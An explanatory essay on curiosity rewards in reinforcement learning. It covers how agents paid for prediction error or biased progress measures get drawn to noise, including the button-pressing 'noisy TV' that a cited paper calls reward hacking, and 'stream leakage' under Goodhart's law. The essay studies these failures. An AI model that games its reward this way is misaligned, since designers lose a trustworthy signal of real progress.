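# Stream leakage and noisy-TV curiosity: how an agent that picks its own training data can inflate its progress reward

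## What is a progress reward, and why would an agent choose its own data?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward usually comes from a task, such as points in a game or a signal that a robot arm has picked up a cup. A progress reward comes from the agent's own learning. The system tests how well the agent predicts something, lets it learn, tests it again, and uses the improvement as the reward.

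Researchers class this as a form of intrinsic motivation, a term they borrowed from psychology. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) uses the definition of the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, in which intrinsic motivation means doing an activity for its own satisfaction, as with a crossword puzzle, and extrinsic motivation means doing it for some separate outcome. The distinction is easier to draw for software, where extrinsic reward comes from the environment and the learning system calculates intrinsic reward internally. A designer can add the two together, as in the example in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005), or set the extrinsic reward to zero to study the effect of curiosity alone.

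### Why the agent picks

An agent that acts in a world almost always influences its own training data. A robot that turns left sees whatever is on the left, and its model then trains on that. So the designer has to decide how the agent should choose its data.

Engineers can write a curriculum by hand, with easy exercises first and hard ones later. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that someone must then design graded versions of every task and a reward function for each, which is impractical for a robot that should eventually learn thousands of tasks. Engineers are also poor judges of which tasks will be easy for a learning algorithm.

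Another option is to let the agent explore at random, but this wastes a lot of time. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, identifies two kinds of waste: training on parts of the world that the model already predicts well, and training on parts where it is unlikely to improve. His test used a toy world with 100 states, whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly deterministic. When the agent's reward steered it towards expected improvement, the model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. This saving, though measured in a very small world, is the basic reason to let an agent choose its own data.

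Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* that when the task reward is rare or far off, an agent could spend the time learning skills or a model of the world, which may be useful later.

Their testbed shows the whole arrangement in about its simplest form. An agent faces N separate prediction tasks. At each step it picks one and receives a single noisy sample, and the predictor for that task moves its estimate part of the way towards the sample: with an estimate of 10, a sample of 14 and a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 10.4. The system computes an intrinsic reward from the predictor's learning statistics, and a bandit algorithm (a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown) makes the tasks that paid well more likely to come up again. Stripped of its details, the loop runs like this:

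1. The agent chooses some data.
2. The model trains on the data.
3. The system scores the result.
4. The agent receives the score as reward.
5. The agent updates its preferences and chooses again.

The designer wants a low error averaged over all N tasks in the testbed. The agent never observes that average, because it sees only one noisy target per step. Its reward is therefore a proxy for the designer's goal, and how step 3 computes that reward matters a good deal.

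### Log-loss, entropy and what a model can hope to learn

A predictive model here is one that assigns probabilities to what might come next. The standard measure of its error is log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened, measured in nats. A model that assigned 90% to the actual outcome has a loss of 0.105 nats, and one that assigned it 10% has a loss of 2.303. For a fair coin, a model that assigns 50% to each side has a loss of 0.693 nats on every toss.

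Log-loss is also a measure of compression. A good predictor can be used to compress data by giving short codes to the events it assigns high probability and longer codes to the rest. The log-loss is then approximately the length of the code. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the fair coin's loss of 0.693 nats per toss is one bit. "Learning progress" and "compression progress" therefore mean the same thing for most purposes.

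Now take a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A model that knows this still cannot call each toss, and its average loss is 0.325 nats. No model can do better on average. That minimum is the entropy of the source, and for a random source it acts as a floor under the loss, the entropy floor. A model that wrongly treats the coin as fair incurs 0.693 on average, which splits into 0.325 of irreducible uncertainty, which no amount of training will remove, and 0.368 of reducible uncertainty, which is the model's own ignorance. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, use the general form of this split:

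average log-loss = entropy of the source + divergence of the model from the source

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The split also applies to a fair coin. A model that is 90% sure of heads has an average loss of 1.204 nats, of which 0.511 is reducible. So a model can still learn a little from a random source, namely that it is random and with what odds.

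In practice, a learner may get stuck well above the floor. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives the digits of π as an example. A short program can generate all of them, so they aren't random, but a simple statistical learner that predicts each digit from the last few will do no better than chance.

### Three things a designer can pay for

Let θ_{t−1} and θ_t be the model before and after the update at step t, and let L(θ, D) be the average log-loss of model θ on data from a distribution D. At step t, the agent chooses a distribution P_t and trains on data from it. The sequence of data it trains on is its stream. Q is the sealed audit, a fixed test distribution that the agent cannot select, alter, train on or inspect, except through whatever scores the designer releases.

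Suppose a weather model holds a single number, the chance of rain on any day in any place, currently 40%. The agent chooses to train on records from a desert, where it rains on 10% of days, and the update lowers the number to 30%. The sealed audit consists of records from all over the world, in which it rains on 40% of days. The same update gets three quite different rewards, depending on how the reward is calculated.

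| What the designer pays for | Formula | Reward for the desert update |
|---|---|---|
| Level of error on the chosen data (prediction-error reward) | L(θ_{t−1}, P_t) | 0.551 |
| Fall in error on the chosen data (stream-scored progress) | L(θ_{t−1}, P_t) − L(θ_t, P_t) | 0.551 − 0.441 = +0.110 |
| Fall in error on the sealed audit (audit progress) | L(θ_{t−1}, Q) − L(θ_t, Q) | 0.673 − 0.696 = −0.023 |

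The model learned something about deserts but became slightly worse at forecasting the world at large. A prediction-error reward depends on how wrong the model was to begin with, regardless of whether it improved. Stream-scored progress measures only the gain on deserts. Audit progress is negative, and the agent is penalized for it. The definition keeps the sign, so a loss on the audit lowers the reward by as much as an equal gain would raise it.

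### How the idea developed

The earliest proposals rewarded an agent for the level of its prediction error. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) rewarded an agent whenever its model's expectations failed to match what it then observed. "Boredom" was supposed to need no separate mechanism. As the model learns from its mistakes, the mismatch and the reward shrink, and the agent moves on to something it cannot yet predict. The scheme assumes that learning will reduce error wherever error is high. In his 2005 history of the idea, Schmidhuber calls that assumption optimistic.

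Rewarding prediction error fails wherever the world contains chance, because the errors there never go away and the agent has no reason to leave. Later researchers named this trap the noisy TV. The paper with the 100-state world, also from 1991, makes this objection and changes the reward. Schmidhuber added a second module that learns how wrong the world model tends to be in each situation, and rewarded the agent for the change in that estimate after each update. The agent gained reward when the expected error fell and lost reward when it rose. The idea of a signed progress reward is therefore about as old as artificial curiosity.

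Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner applied learning progress to robots. On a baby's play mat, their robot first spent its time on things that were easy to learn, then shifted to harder ones, and it avoided situations in which there was nothing to learn. They also identified a weakness in some earlier progress rewards, which compared a robot's recent error rate with its error rate a little before, even if it had switched activities in between. Under such a rule, a robot that stops trying to grip an object and turns to something more predictable is rewarded because its error rate drops. Oudeyer and colleagues note that this reward can be larger than the reward for acquiring a skill. Other systems of the time compared errors only across similar situations.

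The 2008 paper restates the whole programme in terms of compression. The agent stores everything it has ever observed, keeps trying to compress the record further, receives a reward in proportion to the bits it saves, and picks actions that it expects to yield more savings. Neither a dark room nor a screen of white noise is worth watching on this account. The dark room is soon perfectly predictable and the white noise never will be, so in both cases compression stops improving. Schmidhuber takes the principle a long way, to music, jokes and the work of physicists, but the formula underneath is plain:

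reward = loss of the old compressor on the history − loss of the new compressor on the same history

He says explicitly that both compressors must be tested on the same data, so the robot's switching activities no longer counts as an improvement. But that data is "the history so far", which records what the agent chose to look at.

### Why people trusted it, and what the trust rests on

The traditional case for progress rewards is that an agent cannot fake them. It gains nothing from noise, which it cannot learn to compress, or from material it has already mastered, so it can earn reward only by learning. Mittal and Gupta call this the folk claim that the reward is "credible", and they argue that the claim is too broad as it stands.

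A progress reward does reflect a real improvement on whatever data the system uses for scoring. In the desert example, the reward of 0.110 was for a real improvement on deserts. Whether the designer should care depends on how the scored data relates to the data on which the designer wants the model to do well. Schmidhuber's 2008 paper connects the two by openly assuming that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help in predicting the future. That seems fair for an observer whose past is a reasonable sample of what is coming, but it is much less safe for an agent that chooses its own data by how much reward the data brings.

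In the 1991 experiment, the agent earned its reward from the states it visited, but the experimenter measured success on every deterministic reaction in the world, regardless of where the agent had been. This measure was in effect a fixed test. The reward and the test results happened to move together in that tiny world, but nothing in the reward guaranteed this.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure hard enough. Here the measure is progress on P_t, the goal is progress on Q, and the optimiser is a learning algorithm designed to find any available reward.

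Stream leakage is reward that an agent earns on its own stream without a matching improvement on the sealed audit. All of the 0.110 reward from the desert was leakage. Scoring on Q prevents leakage because the signed rewards then add up to the total fall in audit loss, whatever data the agent chose.

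## Why does an agent paid for surprise end up watching noise?

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, calculate an agent's prediction-error reward as the log-loss of its model on whatever comes next:

r_t = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

Suppose the agent can look at either a light that is always on or a fair coin that is flipped at every step. Its model starts with a 50% chance for "on" and a 50% chance for heads. For the light, it sets the chance of "on" to (times on + 1) / (looks + 2).

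| Look | Light: reward | Light: total so far | Coin: reward | Coin: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2nd | 0.405 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 10th | 0.095 | 2.398 | 0.693 | 6.931 |
| 100th | 0.010 | 4.615 | 0.693 | 69.3 |
| 1,000th | 0.001 | 6.909 | 0.693 | 693.1 |

As the model learns the light, its error and the reward both fall towards zero. Its error on the coin is at the entropy floor from the start, so every toss gives a reward of 0.693 for as long as the agent watches. (If the model applied the counting rule to the coin too, its estimate would fluctuate around 50% and the average reward would be slightly higher.) A thousand looks at the light give about as much total reward as ten tosses of the coin.

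The coin also draws the agent away from things it could learn. Suppose a dial has ten positions and is stuck on one of them. A model that starts at 10% for each position has a loss of 2.303 on the first look, so the dial initially gives much more reward than the coin. After eight looks, the same kind of counting rule gives the right position a probability of 50%. The next look gives a reward of 0.693, the same as a coin toss, and after that the coin gives more. The agent therefore leaves the dial when the model's probability for the right position is still only about 50%.

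A noisier source distracts the agent sooner because, as Burda and colleagues note, the agent seeks out the transitions with the highest entropy. A screen of 84 by 84 pixels, each independently black or white with equal probability, gives a reward of 4,891 nats per frame, which is more than almost anything worth learning can give.

Many systems use squared error instead of log-loss, and the floor is then the variance of the source. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. In the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half the cells show 200 coin-flip pixels, and the floor for the unsquared error in those cells is √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07.

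Randomness is only one reason a prediction error can stay high. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four: too little training data, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a training process that fails to find the best model available. Only the shortage of data is a reason to explore. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm with a bunch of keys. The keys' motion isn't strictly random, but it is so hard to predict that the robot could play with them indefinitely.

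### Noise the agent can switch on

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes state noise, which is there without the agent causing it, like leaves moving outside a window, from action-triggered noise, which the agent causes, for instance by pressing a button that brings up a random picture.

When noise in the state follows the agent everywhere, it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place over another. Suppose static covers a corner of the camera image in every room and adds 5 nats to the reward at every step. A new room that would have given 3 nats now gives 8, and a familiar room that would have given nothing now gives 5, so the new room is still ahead by 3. The static does make the reward more erratic, which slows learning. Static confined to one room is more dangerous, because the agent can go and stay there.

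A remote control makes the problem worse. The agent gets a reward of 5 nats for pressing the button and nothing for not pressing it, and it can press the button from anywhere. An agent that tries actions at random will soon find the button, and reinforcement learning then makes the press more likely. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the result as reward hacking, since the agent maximises its reward by watching a screen that teaches it nothing useful. Ignoring anything that the agent's actions don't affect would not prevent this, because pressing the button changes the screen.

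The line between the two kinds is not always clear. Researchers often make Atari games less predictable with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of the new one. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that an agent cannot trap itself with this kind of noise, because the randomness doesn't depend on what the agent does. But the 2018 paper on random network distillation describes an agent that did roughly that in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent, which had a prediction-error bonus, kept going back and forth between two rooms. It couldn't control the noise, but it could choose to stay at the boundary, where one repeated step decides which room appears next, so the model could never predict the screen. Its mean final score was 400, compared with 2,497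 for an agent with no curiosity bonus.

### The television experiment

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents with curiosity as the only reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. They saw no noisy-TV effect in the games, so they built an environment to produce one.

In one experiment, an agent started in a 3D maze of nine rooms, in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, whereas agents that also received a prediction-error reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

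The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough. This result is milder than the thought experiment's prediction that the agent never leaves. But these agents had a reason to leave, the +1 at the goal, that a purely curious agent would not have. With only about three runs behind each curve, the experiment is good evidence that the pull is strong but little evidence of whether it is permanent.

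### Predicting only what the agent affects

Schmidhuber's 1991 progress reward was already one way to deal with noise. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues set it aside because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. The random network distillation paper also says such methods take a lot of computation and are hard to scale. Both teams kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent had to predict.

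The 2017 method is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM. Its authors use the example of leaves in a breeze, which nobody can predict pixel by pixel and which make no difference to the agent. They wanted a description of the scene that leaves such things out. To get one, they trained a network to look at two successive observations, s_t and s_{t+1}, and work out which action a_t the agent took in between. This is an inverse-dynamics model. The network first turns each observation into a list of numbers, its features φ(s). Leaves don't help to identify the action, so the network has no reason to record them. A second network, f, predicts the next features, and its error is the reward:

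φ̂(s_{t+1}) = f(φ(s_t), a_t)

r_t = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences and η sets the scale.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a maze from the game Doom, with white noise covering 40% of the agent's view. The ICM agent got a perfect score. A version that predicted raw pixels performed badly, although it had solved the same maze without the noise. The static was present wherever the agent went, so it seems to have hurt performance by masking the useful part of the reward.

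This test covered only state noise. When the agent has a remote control, a change of picture is evidence that it pressed the button, so training pushes the network to encode the picture in its features, which can then include the unpredictable content. In the television experiment, agents with inverse-dynamics features slowed down too. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a natural case in old gameplay videos of Bank Heist, an Atari game in which a car drives around a maze and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves or enters the maze. A curious agent with these features learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict.

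### Asking a question with a fixed answer

Random network distillation, or RND, doesn't ask the agent to predict what happens next. The designer creates a neural network f with random weights and never trains it. Given an observation x, it outputs an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce that output on the observations the agent collects, and the reward is its error:

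r_t = ‖f̂(x_{t+1}) − f(x_{t+1})‖²

The error tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations than for familiar ones. The coin has two faces, and once f̂ has seen both often enough, neither gives the agent any more reward, even though the next toss is as uncertain as ever. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND's mean score was 8,152, compared with 400 for the agent that went back and forth between rooms and 4,753 for the average human.

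f̂ might learn to copy f perfectly on every input, which would end the reward everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They trained f̂ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so f̂ had not learned to copy f from the zeros alone. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) nevertheless lists the gradual disappearance of the reward as a serious drawback of RND, along with RND's dependence on how the designer initialises the random network.

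The more relevant weakness here is that the reward stays high if the television rarely shows the same picture twice, because almost every frame is new to f̂. Mavor-Parker and colleagues demonstrated this in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with several rooms. They made an action that otherwise did nothing fill about half of the agent's next observation with random values. RND explored well without this television and poorly with it.

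RND can also reward rarity for its own sake. Once the Montezuma's Revenge agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous moments like this remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach.

### Paying for disagreement

Pathak and colleagues proposed in 2019 to train several models, five in their experiments, and reward the agent where the models' predictions differ. Each model starts from different random weights and trains on its own random resample of the data. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

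r_t = average over models of ‖f_i(s_t, a_t) − f̄(s_t, a_t)‖²

where f̄ is the average prediction. Nothing in the formula refers to what actually happens next. For a coin, each model learns to predict a value close to 0.5, and after n tosses the variance between them is about 0.25/n. That is 0.025 after ten tosses and 0.00025 after a thousand, while the squared prediction error stays at 0.25.

A test with handwritten digits gave the same result. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward based on prediction error stayed higher for the 1s however long training lasted, whereas the reward based on disagreement fell almost to zero for both. Disagreement also did better than prediction error in a maze with a television and a remote.

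The variance takes time to fall, though, and an agent can waste that time watching noise. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) placed a random trap next to the starting point in a chain of states. The models had been trained on different outcomes of the same move, so their predictions differed more for that move than for unexplored states farther away. The agent still explored the chain, but more slowly.

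The calculation for the coin also relies on the models being trained on the same situation n times. If the television keeps producing new pictures, n stays small for each picture. This fits the results of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, who found that disagreement worked despite the television in MiniGrid but failed in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where an extra action replaced the game screen with random photographs. In Mario, it did considerably worse when they replaced the photographs with random pixels.

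### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, start from a standard way of dividing expected squared error into three parts: noise in the source, bias in the model, and variance that comes from the particular data the model has seen. A curious agent should go where the variance is large, but it observes only the total. Their aleatoric mapping agent, or AMA, therefore estimates the noise and takes it off. ("Aleatoric" means due to chance.) Its network makes two predictions about the next observation, a mean μ̂ and a variance σ̂² for each pixel, and the reward is

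r_t = ‖s_{t+1} − μ̂_{t+1}‖² − η · (sum of the predicted variances σ̂²)

For the coin, the squared error and the correct variance are both 0.25, so the reward is zero when η = 1. When η = 2, the setting for Mario and Space Invaders, the agent's reward is −0.25 per toss.

The network could cancel any error by predicting an enormous variance, so its training loss has to discourage that. For a single pixel with squared error e, the loss is

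e/σ̂² + λ · log σ̂²

The first term favours a large variance and the second a small one. On average, the best compromise is σ̂² = e/λ, so λ determines how readily the network attributes an error to noise. At λ = 1, its estimate for the coin is the correct value, 0.25. At λ = 10, the estimate is 0.025, and nine-tenths of the coin's reward remains. At λ = 0.1, it is 2.5, ten times too high.

In the Mario and Space Invaders tests, the television trapped four of the five methods, but not AMA. Without the television, RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than AMA. In MiniGrid, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and cut off negative rewards at zero to compensate for overestimated noise. In their tests with η = 1 and the television on, the agent found 92 new states at λ = 0.1, but only 5 at λ = 1. Without the television, it found 100 and 85, so a designer who tuned the agent under those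 conditions could easily miss the problem.

The formula σ̂² = e/λ also has a deeper problem, because e is the model's entire current error, including error from what it has yet to learn. If the variance estimate adapts faster than the mean, the network can treat an unfamiliar but learnable room as noise, and the agent loses its incentive to stay there and learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction is not guaranteed to remove noise cleanly, and that noise estimates may be unreliable on unfamiliar data, which is where an exploring agent spends much of its time.

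## Does paying for improvement instead of error remove the pull of noise?

It depends on which sample the system uses to measure improvement. If it tests the model on the sample the model just trained on, a coin toss looks like progress every time. Testing the model on a new sample from the same source removes this false progress on average.

In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) worked out the difference between rewarding improvement and rewarding error. They wanted a neural network to find its own order through a set of training tasks. At each step, a bandit algorithm picks a task, the network trains on a batch of examples from it, and the bandit is rewarded for how much the network learned. Ideally the reward would measure the effect on the designer's final objective, but that usually takes too much computation, so they compared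 several signals that are easier to compute.

Let x be a sample from the chosen task, and let θ and θ′ be the model before and after it trains on x. L(x, θ) is the loss of model θ on x.

- **Prediction gain** is the fall in loss on the sample the model trained on: L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′).
- **Gradient prediction gain** is a shortcut that avoids running the network a second time: ‖∇L(x, θ)‖². The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss changes with each parameter, and the signal is its squared length.
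- **Self prediction gain** draws a fresh sample x′ from the same task and measures the fall in loss on that: L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′).

Two further signals, target and mean prediction gain, take the fresh sample from the final task or from a task picked at random.

### Progress on a fair coin

Suppose a model predicts coin flips with a single parameter θ and gives heads a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). It starts at θ = 0, so p = 0.5, and it learns by gradient descent with a step size of 0.5. The gradient is p − 1 when the coin lands heads and p when it lands tails.

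The first toss is heads. The update moves θ to 0.25 and p to 0.562, and the loss on heads falls from 0.693 to 0.576, a prediction gain of 0.117. Tails would have moved the model the other way and given the same gain.

If we instead measure the loss on a fresh toss, it is 0.576 for heads and 0.826 for tails. The two are equally likely, so the expected loss is 0.701, which means the update made the model slightly worse.

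Compare this with a light that is always on, using the same model and the same step size:

| Signal | Light, first look | Fair coin, first toss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction gain | +0.117 | +0.117 |
| Gradient prediction gain | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Self prediction gain (average) | +0.117 | −0.008 |

Only self prediction gain differs between the two at this point. After that, prediction gain rewards the coin more. The second look at the light gives 0.090, and the total over any number of looks can never exceed the initial loss of 0.693. The total for the coin has no limit, because each toss pulls p towards the side that came up, the next toss often pulls it back, and the model gains on the latest toss both times. The average gain settles at about 0.125 nats per toss. Six tosses give more reward than the light ever can, and a thousand give about 125 nats. The model's expected loss on a fresh toss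 averages about 0.73, which is worse than when it started.

### Where the extra reward comes from

Graves and colleagues explain the gap with a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line over the length of one update. Training on x with step size α changes the parameters by −α∇L(x, θ). On x itself, the loss then falls by α times the squared length of that gradient. On a fresh sample the fall depends on how far the two samples' gradients agree, and on average it comes to α times the squared length of the *average* gradient. The average of a set of squares is larger than the square of the average, and the difference is the variance:

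expected prediction gain = true expected progress + α × variance of the gradient

The last line of the published derivation leaves out the α. The coin's gradient is −0.5 for heads and +0.5 for tails. The average is zero, so there is no true progress, but the variance is 0.25, so the formula gives a reward of 0.125. The exact figure for the first toss is 0.117 because the update is too large for the straight-line approximation to be exact. The light's gradient is the same on every look, so it has no variance and all of its gain is real.

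Graves and colleagues conclude that when two tasks offer equal progress, a curriculum based on prediction gain will favor the one with higher variance. Gradient prediction gain is worse. For the coin model, the squared gradient is (p − outcome)², which is the squared prediction error, so it rewards error instead of improvement. Linke and colleagues similarly observe that in their testbed, the size of the gradient equals the absolute error.

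Self prediction gain is unbiased under the same approximation, but it is noisier. After the model trains on the first coin toss, the gain is +0.117 if a fresh toss matches that one and −0.133 if it doesn't, so an agent has to average over many tosses to find that there is nothing to gain.

### Why the biased signal often works anyway

Graves and colleagues tested prediction gain on bAbI, a set of 20 types of question about short stories. It clearly beat picking tasks at random, both in speed and in the number of tasks the network completed. Self prediction gain also helped, but less. In another set of tasks, the network had to copy a sequence of bits a given number of times. Both signals were somewhat faster than random choice on these tasks, but gradient prediction gain was much worse than random choice.

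These results are weak evidence that the bias is harmless, because neither set contained anything as random as a coin flip. The story determines the right answer, just as the input determines the right copy. A third experiment came closer, using text generated from 11 statistical models of the King James Bible, which based each character on between zero and ten of the characters before it. Text from the simplest models has the highest entropy and the least structure. A network rewarded for prediction gain started with the noisier sources and then moved towards the more structured text, but more slowly than networks rewarded for the growing complexity of their weights.

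Batch size probably helped, because each batch held 16 or 32 sequences from one task, and averaging over a batch reduces the variance of the gradient. With 32 tosses per update, the coin's reward would fall from 0.125 to about 0.004. Reducing the step size α doesn't have the same effect, because α multiplies the true progress as well as the variance, which leaves the agent's preference between the coin and something learnable roughly unchanged.

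A step size that shrinks on the coin in particular does help. If the model instead uses the earlier counting rule, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), each new toss moves the estimate less than the last, and the prediction gain on the nth toss is only about 1/n. A thousand tosses then give about 6 nats in total instead of 125.

Linke and colleagues call a learner "introspective" if it stops updating when it can't make progress. A learner with a fixed step size, they write, "will forever chase the noise". They built an introspective learner with Autostep, an algorithm that gives each predictor its own step size and adjusts it based on past errors. If the errors keep changing sign, the predictor is probably overshooting a noisy target, so Autostep reduces the step. If they keep the same sign, the predictor is lagging behind a moving target, and the step stays large. In a test with two noisy targets,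 one drifting target and one constant target, the step sizes for the noisy targets shrank while the one for the drifting target stayed high.

*Curiosity-Critic* writes a one-step version of Schmidhuber's 1991 progress reward as the error on a transition before training on it minus the error on the same transition afterwards. The paper says that this reward fades on unlearnable transitions as training proceeds. For the coin, this holds with the counting rule but not with a fixed step size.

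*Curiosity-Critic* criticizes the old reward for a different reason. It treats the error after the update as an estimate of the noise floor, and argues that an estimate from one sample is very noisy. It therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict that error from the current state and action, and the reward is the model's current error minus the critic's prediction. Averaging over many samples makes the estimate steadier, but the estimate is still too low. After the model updates on the first toss of the coin, its error on that same toss is 0.576, while the true floor is 0.693. A critic trained on such errors will learn the low figure, and with a fixed step size of 0.5 the agent would still earn about 0.125 nats per toss. In the paper's grid world, the method nevertheless produced a more accurate model than prediction error, visit counts or RND, so any leftover reward for noise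 was evidently too small there to do much damage.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each new observation before the model trains on it. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two networks. The dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. The error model g predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its last update. Both networks retrain every N steps, f on a store of past transitions and g on a queue of recent errors.

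When the agent takes action a_t after observation o_t and then sees o_{t+1}, its reward is

r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − log MSE(o_{t+1}, f(o_t, a_t))

MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels. The first term is the old model's expected error and the second is the current model's actual error, both as logarithms. The difference between the logarithms depends only on the ratio of the errors, so halving the error gives a reward of 0.693 whether the error was large or small.

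Suppose the agent has a remote control that brings up random black and white pixels. Once the dynamics model predicts a uniform grey, its squared error is 0.25 on every picture. The error model learns to predict 0.25 after a button press, which matches the actual error, so the reward is zero. With other kinds of noise, the error varies from picture to picture and the reward fluctuates, but its average is still zero because the old and new models predict equally badly.

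LPM doesn't need the television's pictures to repeat, because it only has to learn how wrong its predictions tend to be after the button is pressed. RND and disagreement work poorly when every frame is new, because they have to learn the individual pictures.

The formula can penalise the agent for finding something new. Suppose the agent is used to rooms where the error is 0.01 and walks into a new one where it is 0.5. If the error model predicts 0.01 there too, the reward is log 0.01 − log 0.5, or −3.9. The agent starts to earn a positive reward in the new room only after both models have trained on it and the error has begun to fall. How much this matters depends on how the error model generalises, and LPM agents did explore well in the experiments.

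### Does the reward track information gain?

Information gain measures how much data changes a learner's beliefs. If the learner assigns probabilities to possible models, information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated probabilities from the original ones. Hou and colleagues call the LPM reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain in their abstract, which would mean that more information always brings more reward.

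The theorem they prove is weaker. Under certain assumptions, it shows that

r ≥ (information gain)/c

for a positive constant c, and that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. A lower bound doesn't fix the order of two rewards that both lie above it. Take a learner that is deciding between two models, with c = 1. In the theorem, the reward is then the log-likelihood of the best model minus the average log-likelihood under the learner's original beliefs.

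| | Original probability of the better model | How far the data favour it | Reward | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 50% | 10 nats | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 | 0.69 |
| Case B | 10% | 5 nats | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 1.96 |

Both cases satisfy the theorem, yet the learner gets more information in case B and more reward in case A.

The theorem also covers a slightly different reward from the one the algorithm uses. The theorem's reward compares the two models' errors on the data that caused the update, as prediction gain does, so it can never be negative. The algorithm compares their errors on a new observation, which protects it from the coin but means its reward can often be negative. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about how LPM behaves on noise.

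A second theorem is supposed to show that the error model is necessary. The obvious alternative is to keep a copy of the old dynamics model and test both versions on the new observation, much as self prediction gain does. Hou and colleagues object that this comparison can come out negative even when the learner has gained information. But their proof needs an old model that fits the data better than the new one, and they say that in practice the new model has the best fit or nearly so, which means an old model could fit better only by a little, if at all. The direct comparison also has the advantage that an unusually difficult frame raises both errors, so its effect largely cancels out.

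### The experiments

The first test used the handwritten-digit task from Pathak and colleagues' work on disagreement, in which the image after a 0 is predictable and the image after a 1 is not. A good reward should fall to zero for both. LPM's reward did so after about 150 training steps. AMA, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, needed about 400 and gave the two kinds of transition different rewards along the way, so an agent would have preferred the random digits for a while. A third method, EDT, rewards observations that seem far from anything the agent has seen in the current episode, and its reward stayed higher for the random digits throughout.

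The next environment was a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 reachable states. Curiosity was the only reward. Hou and colleagues tested three versions: one without noise, one with a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and one with an idle action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited 1,347.6 states on average across the three versions, 95.3 more than the next best method.

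According to the paper's text, LPM had the highest coverage in every version, but in the graph's caption EDT is the best without noise, with 1,276.1 states. The caption gives LPM's coverage as 1,434.0 with the noisy wall and 1,340.0 with the photographs. If the average is a simple mean, LPM visited about 1,269 states in the maze without noise. So LPM was roughly level with EDT there, and its advantage came from the noisy versions. Oddly, LPM visited more states with the noisy wall than without it. With ten runs per condition, chance may explain some of that, and perhaps some of the differences between methods.

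The researchers also tested Atari games with the ordinary game score as part of the reward. They added two idle actions to each game, which displayed random photographs in the noisy version. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, another method that rewards novelty, had the best score in Space Invaders without noise but lost its entire score when noise was added. In a small grid world with deadly lava, LPM did about as well as ICM, and both did much better than the other methods.

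Together, these results are reasonable evidence that LPM handles noise better than methods based on error or novelty, but they don't show which part of LPM is responsible. None of the methods it was compared with measures learning progress, so we can't tell whether the error model adds anything to a plain comparison of the old and new models on fresh data.

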